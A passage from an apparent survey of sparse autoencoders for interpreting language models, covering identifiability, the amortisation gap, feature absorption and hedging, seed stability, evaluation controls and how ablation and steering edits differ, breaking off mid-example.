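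Language models easily supply enough activations, but they may violate the other conditions. Related concepts could have similar directions. Many features form hierarchies, so they don't vary freely. For example, a text about snakes is also about animals. Nobody knows how many features an activation contains.

Even a unique decomposition may not minimise the SAE loss. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the true features are the unique optimum in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every activation contains at most one feature. Outside this limit, some features can shrink or vanish. The proof also assumes that no two feature directions have a positive cosine, which rules out the pentagon. SAEs for language models typically have dozens of active latents, so this result gives little assurance that they recover the true features.

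In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) study a weaker property that researchers can test without knowing the features. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent training runs on unlimited data learn almost the same directions and amounts, apart from order and sign. If two runs disagree, at least one is wrong, but runs that agree could both be wrong in the same way.

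They prove that stable directions do not determine which latents activate. For some dictionaries, any encoder has an alternative that reconstructs activations to within the same error but activates different latents on some of them. In the pentagon, for example, one encoder could reconstruct the sum of directions 1 and 3 exactly with latents 1 and 3, and another could do so with latent 2 alone.

Their positive result uses a weaker form of the RIP that covers only sets of latents that occur in the data, so researchers can measure it on a trained SAE. If two SAEs satisfy it, rebuild nearly every activation to within an error ε, and use their latents in sufficiently varied combinations, then the differences between their directions and amounts shrink to zero with ε. Practical SAEs are still some way from zero error. For example, a TopK SAE on the small language model Pythia-160M left a squared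 error of 0.166 on activations scaled to length 1.

### The amortisation gap

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) showed in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an encoder that replaces the search of classical sparse coding with a single step can miss the best sparse code, even if the decoder directions are exactly right. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap, because using one function in place of many separate searches spreads, or amortises, the computation.

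Three directions in a plane, 120° apart, are enough to show the problem. Each pair has a cosine of −0.5, and d_1 + d_2 + d_3 = 0. Let at most two features be active at a time, each at strength 1. If the encoder directions equal the decoder directions and the biases are zero, the pre-activations p and amounts z are

feature 1 alone: p = (1, −0.5, −0.5), z = (1, 0, 0)

features 1 and 2: p = (0.5, 0.5, −1), z = (0.5, 0.5, 0)

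The first code is exact. In the second, the right latents are active but at half their true amounts, so ablating latent 1 would remove only half of feature 1.

No other weights or biases would fix this. For latent 1 to have the amount 1 in both cases, adding d_2 must leave its pre-activation unchanged, so e_1 · d_2 = 0. By the same argument, e_1 · d_3 = 0. But d_1 = −d_2 − d_3, so e_1 · d_1 = 0 too, and latent 1 cannot respond to feature 1. A search would find the right answer, because amounts of 1 and 1 are the only non-negative ones that rebuild d_1 + d_2 exactly with two latents or fewer. O'Neill and colleagues use an argument about matrix rank to prove the general version, which applies whenever there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active together.

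The theorem has limited force because it concerns only the exact recovery of every possible sparse code. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it is compatible with earlier proofs that a one-step encoder recovers most random codes if its weights start close to the true dictionary. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough.

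O'Neill and colleagues tested encoders on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three features active at a time. They scored each encoder by the correlation between its learned codes (the amounts of each feature) and the true ones. When they trained encoders on the true codes, one with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the one-step encoder. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. When the methods had to learn both the codes and the dictionary, classical sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the SAE.

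Nelson and colleagues separated the encoder's errors from the dictionary's at a more realistic size. They generated 768-dimensional activations, each from 40 of 4,096 random directions, and trained several SAEs on them with different random seeds. For each pair of SAEs, they divided the number of latents active in both by the number active in either. With a one-step encoder this overlap was 0.49, although the learned directions matched with an average cosine of 0.94. A search algorithm that used the same learned directions raised the overlap to 0.91, so most of the disagreement came from the encoder. SAEs whose encoder repeats its step five times reached 0.997.

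All these SAEs allowed negative amounts. An ordinary TopK SAE had an overlap of 0.11, but half of the amounts in the synthetic data were negative, and a TopK SAE needs a separate latent for each sign, a disadvantage it may not have in a language model. The five-step encoder's results on synthetic data did not hold for real activations. On Pythia-160M, it reduced the reconstruction error, but the overlap fell from 0.53 to 0.38, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to difficulties in optimisation.

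### Absorption

So far, the errors have come from directions that overlap or from an encoder that is too simple. Hierarchies cause an error even when the directions are perpendicular and the reconstruction is perfect. Let f_1 be the direction for "starts with S" and f_2 the direction for "snake", both of length 1. The word "snake" always activates both features, while "stone" activates only the first. An SAE with one latent per feature has

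encoder directions f_1 and f_2, decoder directions f_1 and f_2.

Now consider the alternative

encoder directions f_1 − f_2 and f_2, decoder directions f_1 and f_1 + f_2.

On "snake", the activation is f_1 + f_2. The first latent's pre-activation is (f_1 − f_2) · (f_1 + f_2) = 1 − 1 = 0, so it stays inactive. The second latent has the value 1 and adds f_1 + f_2, which is the whole activation.

| Word | Activation | Amounts with one latent per feature | Amounts in the alternative |
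| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "stone" | f_1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| "snake" | f_1 + f_2 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| "table" | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Both SAEs rebuild all three activations exactly, but the alternative uses one latent for "snake" instead of two. If 20% of activations contain only the first feature and 5% contain both, the average number of active latents falls from 0.30 to 0.25. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the direction of the general one. They prove that the sum of amounts falls steadily as the absorbed share of f_1 grows from none to all.

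Their proof lets the second decoder direction grow longer than 1. If we hold it at length 1, as many SAEs do, the second latent's activation on "snake" has to be √2, about 1.41. Absorption then lowers the L1 penalty by less, but 1.41 is still less than 2. Training also favors absorption in designs without an L1 penalty. A JumpReLU SAE is trained with a penalty on the number of active latents, which absorption reduces. In a TopK SAE, absorption frees a place for another latent that can reduce the error.

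The first latent then looks like a detector for words starting with S, but it has an exception that can't be predicted from its usual behaviour. Interventions also become harder to interpret, because ablating the first latent does nothing on "snake", although the feature is present, and ablating the second removes two features at once.

Absorption also means that agreement between training runs may not be a step towards the truth. The theorem by Nelson and colleagues assumes that, for any latent, two activations can share that latent and no other. An SAE with one latent per feature violates this assumption, because two activations that share "snake" also share "starts with S". With full absorption, they share only the "snake" latent, so the assumption holds and training runs could agree on the wrong dictionary.

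Chanin and colleagues tested the argument on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, using an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the specific one) could fire only alongside another (the general one), absorption appeared in that pair but did not affect the other two. Absorption was partial when the specific feature sometimes fired without the general one. When this happened 5% of the time, the general latent still fired when both features were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

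### Measuring absorption in real models

To look for absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues studied the first letter of each token, a property whose correct value they always knew. They gave the model, usually Gemma 2 2B, a few words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another word. They then trained a linear probe for each letter. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of an activation's entries, using weights learned from labelled examples.

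The measurement goes as follows:

1. Find the latents that track a letter. Starting from the best one, they add further latents as long as each addition improves classification noticeably, so that separate latents for "L" and "l", for instance, both count.
2. Find tokens that the probe classifies correctly although none of these latents is active.
3. On those tokens, estimate how much ablating each remaining latent would lower the logit of the correct letter relative to the other letters.
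4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect points slightly along the probe's direction (a cosine above 0.025) and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens that the probe correctly assigns to the letter.

In a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 3, latent 6510 activates on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", activates there. Its decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's, but its activation is about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount of the probe's direction to the residual stream. Ablating latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the probe's direction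 from the latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. This is strong evidence that the latent for "short" supplied the information about the first letter.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher rates, as expected from the derivation. The measured rates are probably too low, because the metric misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the general latent still fires weakly. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved information about the letter to the position where the model gives its answer, so ablations at the original word have little effect. They set the thresholds by inspecting examples, so the existence of absorption is better established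 than its exact frequency.

### Hedging and the wrong L0

A dictionary that is too small fails in a different way. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied an SAE with a single latent and two perpendicular features. As above, f_1 occurs alone on 20% of activations and together with f_2 on 5%. Ideally, the latent would represent only f_1 and leave f_2 unreconstructed, giving an average squared error of 0.05.

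The SAE can reduce its average error by mixing the features. If we tilt both the encoder and decoder directions towards f_2 by 13°, the reconstruction gets slightly worse when f_1 is alone and much better when both are present, and the average error falls to 0.038, the minimum for a single direction of length 1. The tilted direction contains 0.24 times as much of f_2 as of f_1. In the experiment, the trained SAE's direction contained about a quarter as much. Raising the L1 penalty did not help, because the mixed latent fires on exactly the same activations as a pure one.

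Correlation between features is enough to cause hedging, even without a hierarchy. When f_2 was more likely in the presence of f_1, a strong enough L1 penalty removed the error. When f_2 was less likely, the latent took on a negative component of f_2 that no penalty removed. With two latents, the SAE learned both correlated features correctly.

To measure hedging in a real model, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both the enlarged SAE and the original. If the old latents had contained parts of features that the new ones represent, the old decoder directions should have changed along the new ones. The measure is the size of this change minus the size of the change along 64 random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, it was largest for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and was still above zero with 65,536. The comparison with random directions may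 overstate hedging, because trained directions, unlike random ones, tend to lie where activations vary most. The measure's steep fall with dictionary size is therefore more convincing than its failure to reach zero.

Enlarging the dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption, so no size avoids both. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, because each of their smaller nested dictionaries is in effect a narrow SAE.

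Researchers set the number of active latents (L0) through k or λ, and they can choose it wrongly, just as they can choose the wrong dictionary size. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested this in a toy model whose activations contained 11 features on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. At 5, every latent was wrong, since an SAE with too few active latents can lower its error by mixing features that tend to occur together. At 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct. If the true L0 of language models is higher than researchers assume, the common practice of preferring the sparser of two SAEs that reconstruct equally well may favor the one with worse features.

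### A large synthetic benchmark

Toy models isolate one cause at a time, but most have only a handful of features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combined the causes at a size closer to real activations. Its generator has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. The features' base probabilities of firing range from 0.0005 to 0.4. The generator arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, where a feature can fire only if its parent does and at most one child of each parent fires at a time. Random correlations also link features across trees.

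The cosine between a feature and its closest neighbour averages 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. With μ = 0.15, the coherence bound guarantees uniqueness for at most three active features, far fewer than 34. The bound is only a sufficient condition, though, so recovery may still be possible.

They trained five kinds of SAE on 200 million activations each. Every SAE had 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because they expect SAEs for language models to have fewer latents than features too. They treated each latent as a detector for the feature closest to its decoder direction and calculated its F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector. The score combines precision, the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present, with recall, the share of the feature's occurrences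 on which the latent activates.

Matryoshka SAEs had the highest F1 of any SAE tested, only about 0.88, although they reconstructed activations poorly. Linear probes trained with the correct labels for the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974. Raising the SAEs' L0 increased recall and lowered precision.

A probe, like an SAE latent, detects a feature in one step by applying a threshold to a weighted sum. Since the probes detect the features almost perfectly, the form of the encoder cannot explain most of the SAEs' detection errors here, so SAE training must have found the wrong weights. This doesn't contradict the amortisation gap, which concerns the exact amount of each feature as well as its detection, but it suggests that a better encoder alone would not be enough.

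Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, picking whichever best fits what remains of the activation. They had the best reconstruction of all the SAEs tested but poor F1 scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, which increases the overlap between features, these SAEs explained more of the variance by using accidental overlaps to reduce the error, but their F1 fell.

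This seems to conflict with the results of Nelson and colleagues, whose five-step encoder was near-perfect. The most likely explanation is that their synthetic data had exactly as many features as the SAE had latents, so a thorough search could find the true code. In the benchmark, three quarters of the features have no latent of their own, and a thorough search can fit them with unrelated latents. Expressive encoders are not always harmful on real activations. On GPT-2 small, O'Neill and colleagues found that latents from an encoder with a hidden layer scored higher than those of an ordinary SAE on an automated test of interpretability.

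Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the benchmark as a lower bound, because an SAE that fails when every feature is a linear direction by construction is unlikely to work in a language model, where some features may not be. This argument holds only if the synthetic data are no harder than real activations in other respects. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they correlate or how deep their hierarchies are, and a wrong setting could make the benchmark harder than the real task. Some of the results match earlier findings in language models, including the good performance of Matryoshka SAEs and the advantage of probes. That makes the settings more plausible, but many different settings could produce the same ranking.

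A high score would be even harder to interpret, because an SAE could recover all 16,384 synthetic features and still miss whatever a language model stores in a form the generator doesn't include. The generator includes overlap, correlation and hierarchy because researchers already suspected that these cause problems for real SAEs. It has no curved or many-dimensional features, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that real networks may contain "unknown unknowns" that nobody has thought to model.

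## What trained dictionaries look like on real networks

Researchers have no list of a language model's true features, so they check its dictionary for properties that a correct one should have. It should reconstruct activations accurately, its latents should respond to recognisable things, and a second training run should find the same latents. These checks don't require measuring how any single latent affects the output. Failing one counts against a dictionary, but passing may mean little, because dictionaries of random networks and partly random dictionaries also pass some of them.

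### Variance explained and loss recovered

Variance explained compares an SAE's squared error with that of a trivial guess, the mean activation:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − mean activation‖²)

It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than the mean. Loss recovered measures the damage to the model's predictions instead. The prediction loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers compute it with the original activations, with the SAE's reconstructions in their place, and with zeros in their place:

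loss recovered = (L_zeros − L_SAE) / (L_zeros − L_original)

Replacing activations with zeros usually ruins the predictions, so an SAE can easily recover a high percentage of the loss. Suppose the loss is 3 with the original activations, 13 with zeros and 3.2 with the reconstructions. The SAE then recovers 98% of the loss, but the remaining increase of 0.2 lowers the typical probability of the right token by 18%.

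Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that an SAE can explain most of the variance in activations while recovering few of the true features. They generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When some features were thousands of times more frequent than others, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance.

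### Describing what a latent responds to

Researchers can judge a latent by reading the texts that activate it most and looking for a common theme. People can't do this quickly enough for tens of thousands of latents, so language models now do most of it. In the version that Korznikov and colleagues used, one model reads up to 15 strongly activating texts and writes a short description, such as "sentiment terms". A second model sees only the description and 100 texts, half of which activate the latent, and predicts which ones do. The automated interpretability score is the second model's accuracy, so guessing scores 0.5.

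Trained SAEs tend to score well above that. A BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B averaged 0.90 over 200 randomly chosen latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, report an average of 0.72 on Pythia-160M, with a quarter of latents below 0.62. The two averages can't be compared directly because the language models, SAEs and test sets all differed.

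The score also rarely reflects a latent's failure to fire on text that fits its description, because the non-activating texts are random and seldom fit the description. A latent that fires on every mention of a watermelon and one that fires on only half of them can both score close to 1.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define feature sensitivity as the probability that a latent fires on new text similar to its own activating examples. For each latent, they collect 15 activating snippets and ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten more texts of the same kind. They estimate sensitivity as the fraction of the new texts that activate the latent. In early trials, giving the model a description of the latent made the new texts less likely to activate it, apparently because descriptions were often too general, so they leave the description out.

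They applied this to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Among the 1,347 latents with an automated score of at least 0.9, only 82 (about 6%) had poor sensitivity, firing on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on no more than a fifth. The automated scores did not show which latents these were. Over all the latents studied, the correlation between automated score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

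A low sensitivity could mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote bad imitations. To check this, Tian and colleagues showed annotators 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their latents, mixed with real examples and texts written for other latents. The annotators rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from a latent's examples, compared with 83% of the real examples. Most of the failed texts were therefore ones that people would expect to activate the latent.

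Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. It also fell with size in all seven designs tested on smaller SAEs, including Matryoshka. Absorption would produce such a decline, but the test does not identify the cause. The test also excludes rare latents and those that stop firing when their examples are cut short. These made up 51% of latents at the smaller size and 79% at the larger, so we know little about the sensitivity of most latents in the largest dictionaries.

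### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. Because latents have no natural order, they matched them across the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They paired the encoder directions and the decoder directions separately, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

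By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. After training seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found that about 35% of the latents in any one of the nine had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents had low automated scores, but some were easy to describe. One, with a score of 0.87, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent assigned to it in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, and the average cosine between the two was only 0.10. A single training run can therefore miss latents as interpretable as the ones it finds.

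The overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents were active, and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. This helps explain why earlier work on GPT-2, including that of Braun and colleagues, found more than 90% of latents shared, since those SAEs used a ReLU and had fewer latents.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a different seed. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity to its own of at least 0.7. This share averaged about 0.75, much higher than the overlap on Pythia-160M. The pairing method can't explain the gap, because one-to-one pairing gave almost the same matches. More likely reasons are the smaller dictionary, the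 different model and layer, and a criterion that ignores the encoder.

Few latents were near the average. Most reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none, and the proportions depended on the design:

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Found in at least 95% of runs | Found in at most 5% of runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
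| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

At a variance explained of 0.902, the TopK SAEs had three times as many unstable latents as the JumpReLU SAEs. More training reduced the instability, but with k = 64, about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable latents seem to matter less individually. Removing random groups of them damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing groups of stable latents a quarter as large. Unstable latents also fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions mentioned substrings more than three times as often.

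Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable directions, taken together, occupy a similar part of activation space in every run. They attribute this to the SAE finding the right region but having several equally good ways to divide it. In a plane, for example, many pairs of directions can represent the same vectors, and the pair an SAE learns may depend on its initialization. They tested this with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the plane, but the features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run.

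This mechanism could account for much of the instability, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains every unstable latent. If it is right, a latent that fails to reappear need not represent noise, and the other dictionary probably contains the same information. That helps anyone who wants to know what an activation contains, but it is weaker support for treating single latents as the network's own units. Paulo and Belrose's description of an SAE as "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" still seems right. Absorption shows that stable latents can also be wrong.

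### Larger dictionaries split and combine latents

The size of a dictionary also affects which features it learns. In one of Bricken and colleagues' SAEs, a single latent responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger SAE had three such latents, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. This is called feature splitting. If splitting were the only effect of size, a larger dictionary would be a more detailed version of a smaller one.

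In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes by moving latents from one into another, a method they call stitching. They found that some latents in the larger SAEs were combinations of several latents in the smaller ones, rather than fragments of single latents.

The sparsity penalty can favor latents that represent combinations of features. Suppose texts come in three languages and on three topics. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each language and each topic, with two active on every text. An SAE with nine latents can use one for each combination, such as "French and law", with only one active on every text. Both dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations, and the larger one is sparser, but it has no single latent for French.

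To look for features that combine simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It splits a direction into a few simpler ones, as we could split "French and law" into "French" and "law". The dictionary size a researcher chooses therefore partly determines what looks like a single feature.

### How much data the latents need

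*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with SAEs trained on 500 million. The SAEs needed little data for good reconstruction. On Gemma 2 2B, a ReLU SAE with 16,384 latents recovered 99.3% of the loss after 5 million activations and 99.5% after 500 million. This was an easy case, because more than 1,200 latents were active at a time, but other SAEs also came close to the full-data result by 25 million activations.

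The latents themselves took much longer to settle. Ghosh and colleagues used the same pairing method as Paulo and Belrose. The table gives the percentage of latents for which the encoder and decoder pairings chose the same partner in the 500-million SAE, and the percentage that also had both cosines above 0.7:

| Training activations | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared |
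| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

If both pairings give a latent the same partner, that is weak evidence that the two latents match. In one such pair, with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, one latent responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

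The shared percentages are hard to interpret without a ceiling, such as the overlap between two SAEs trained on all 500 million activations. Paulo and Belrose's results suggest this overlap would be well below 100%, so 29% may be less of a shortfall than it seems. However, two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs began from the same random weights. If they did, the overlap between SAEs with independent starting weights could be lower.

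More data would not guarantee agreement. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the latents converge if the loss has a single best dictionary and training finds it, but neither condition is certain to hold for a real network.

They also tried selecting activations that were far apart instead of choosing them at random, which raised automated interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons but made reconstruction worse. The selected activations were unusually long, by as much as 29% on average, so the higher scores came from SAEs trained on a less representative sample.

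### Sets of active latents

Researchers often treat the whole set of latents active on an activation as a description of its contents. If each latent stood for one property, adding a compatible property should activate more latents while the others stay active. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this by adding up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns. For example, they compared the latents active on "shovel" in "This is a shovel" with those active on the same word in "This is a yellow shovel".

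Adding adjectives to a noun typically switched off 20–60% of the noun's latents, and more adjectives switched off more of them. The losses were often larger in later layers. The main results are for an SAE on Gemma 3 270M, but the pattern was broadly similar in models of up to 27 billion parameters. In a toy model with known features, however, sufficiently wide SAEs kept the existing latents when another feature was added.

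Absorption could cause such losses, but Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to reduce it, did about as badly as the others. Bolik and colleagues also doubt that interference between overlapping directions is large enough to cause them. In the middle layers, about 60% of the latents that switched off after one adjective had been active at some earlier layer. Most of these had pre-activations near zero on the noun, so the adjective had not pushed them strongly negative.

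These results are a good reason not to read a set of active latents as a list of properties, but they are weaker evidence that the SAE has lost something the network still represents. The adjective changes the noun's position and what is likely to follow it, so the network itself may represent "shovel" differently in the two sentences. Treating latents as either on or off also makes a small drop below the threshold look like a complete loss.

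*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) examined changes in amount instead. The researchers altered 1,000 prompts by adding irrelevant context, wrapping them in a different format or making small edits to words and punctuation, then compared latents at the same token of the original request. In all 27 SAEs tested, changes of context and format shifted latents more than small edits did.

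The shifts were also partly predictable. Mei and Ma selected latents that had changed strongly and repeatedly in one direction. On new variants, these latents moved in the same direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for randomly chosen latents of similar responsiveness. Much of the instability is therefore a regular response to context. This makes a latent's activation harder to compare between prompts, because a difference may reflect the surrounding text rather than the request.

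### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues also tested how well an SAE performs when part of it is random. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, along with three restricted versions. The first kept its random decoder directions fixed and learned only the encoder. The second kept its random encoder directions fixed. The third, called "soft-frozen", let the decoder directions move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

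The soft-frozen SAEs came close to the fully trained ones, explaining 79% of the variance versus 85% and scoring 0.88 versus 0.90 on automated interpretability. They did at least as well on RAVEL, which measures how well one attribute of an entity can be edited without disturbing the others. The fully frozen versions explained only 58–60% of the variance and had lower RAVEL scores. But the best single latent in an SAE with a frozen decoder predicted concepts such as sentiment with an accuracy of 0.70, the same as in a fully trained SAE. With so many latents, some are likely to correlate with almost any concept by chance.

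"Soft-frozen" directions are less random than the name suggests. Take a random starting direction r of length 1 and a feature f of length 1, perpendicular to r. The direction

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 f

also has length 1 and satisfies the constraint, since its cosine with r is 0.8. Its cosine with the feature is 0.6, whereas a random direction in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a great deal, and its good results show mainly that the benchmarks barely penalise directions that are far from exact.

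The automated score depends only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Both versions with a restricted decoder could train their encoder freely, so the frozen encoder is the stricter test for this score, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. This experiment therefore does not show that random latents are as interpretable as trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. If a new design clearly beat the restricted versions, they would count that as stronger evidence that it had learned real features.

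In ordinary training, decoder directions stay close to their starting points, while the loss levels off early. This observation motivated the soft-frozen version and may partly explain the dependence on random seeds. That explanation fits the finding that overlap is lowest in large dictionaries and after short training.

### Random networks

A more drastic control keeps the SAE and randomises the language model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can get automated scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained transformers. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so the result seems at first to suggest that SAEs create the structure they find.

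A random network still carries each token's embedding forward in the residual stream, so the same word tends to produce similar activations in different sentences. An SAE can learn a latent for that word, and a language model can describe the latent correctly. The description's high score then accurately measures how well it predicts the latent's activation, but it isn't evidence that the network learned the feature.

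Other measures do distinguish trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents reappeared across seeds, although automated scores could still be high. Farnik and colleagues found that the slopes between latents were also much less sparse in a random model. The random-weights control is therefore stronger evidence against the automated score than against SAEs, and it is a reason to report stability across seeds alongside that score.

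Even a stable latent with an accurate description and perfect sensitivity may track something that the later layers never use.

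## Changing a latent and rerunning the network

To find out whether the later layers use a latent, researchers measure the finite-difference effect F(h + Δ) − F(h). The meaning of this effect depends on how they choose Δ.

### Four kinds of edit

Let z_i be the amount of latent i on the current token and d_i its decoder direction. The four standard edits all move the activation along d_i:

zero ablation: Δ = −z_i d_i

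mean ablation: Δ = (z̄_i − z_i) d_i

patching from another prompt: Δ = (z_i′ − z_i) d_i

steering: Δ = α d_i

Here z̄_i is the latent's average amount over a reference text, z_i′ is its amount on the other prompt, and α is a number the researcher picks.

Zero ablation measures the effect of removing a latent, and mean ablation measures the effect of setting it to its average activation. Most latents are inactive on most tokens, so their averages are close to zero and the two edits have nearly the same effect. The effects can differ a lot for a latent that is active most of the time. Patching depends on how the latent's activation differs between two prompts. If a latent has the same activation on "The city of Paris is located in the country of" and on the same sentence about Tokyo, patching it has no effect, even if the model could not name any country without it. Steering also works on inactive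 latents.

Suppose the output depends on one latent, z, as F(z) = 4·tanh(z/2). Tanh is steep near zero and almost flat further out, so F levels off just below 4 as z grows. The latent's current value is 3 and its mean is 1.

| Edit | New amount | Output | Effect | Effect per unit of change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 3.62 | | |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | −3.62 | 1.21 |
| Mean ablation | 1 | 1.85 | −1.77 | 0.89 |
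| Steering by +3 | 6 | 3.98 | +0.36 | 0.12 |

One latent thus has three different effects on the same token. A researcher who only steers would conclude that the latent hardly matters, although it accounts for the whole output. The effects still differ after dividing each by the size of its edit, because they also depend on the latent's starting value. Adding 3 to the latent when it is inactive would raise the output by 3.62, ten times as much as adding 3 to its current value.

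When a function levels off, ablating one latent at a time can also miss latents that do the same job. Suppose two latents have amounts z_1 = z_2 = 3 and the output is 4·tanh((z_1 + z_2)/2), which is 3.98. Ablating either one lowers the output by only 0.36, but ablating both lowers it by 3.98. Groups of latents are therefore worth ablating as well as single ones.

### Keeping the reconstruction error in place

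The obvious way to ablate a latent is to encode the activation, set the latent's amount to zero, decode, and insert the result into the network. But this also deletes the reconstruction error, so the edit is really

Δ = −(h − ĥ) − z_i d_i.

For example, suppose the output is 4·tanh(t/2), where t is a quantity in the activation. Let t = 3, with latent i, the other latents and the reconstruction error each contributing 1. Replacing the activation with the decoded vector without latent i lowers t to 1 and changes the output by −1.77, but half of the reduction in t comes from removing the reconstruction error.

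There are two ways to avoid this. One is to add the error back, so that the edited activation is h − z_i d_i, and compare with the original activation. The other is to leave the error out of both runs and compare ĥ − z_i d_i with ĥ. Both subtract the same vector, but from different starting points:

error added back: F(2) − F(3) = 3.05 − 3.62 = −0.57

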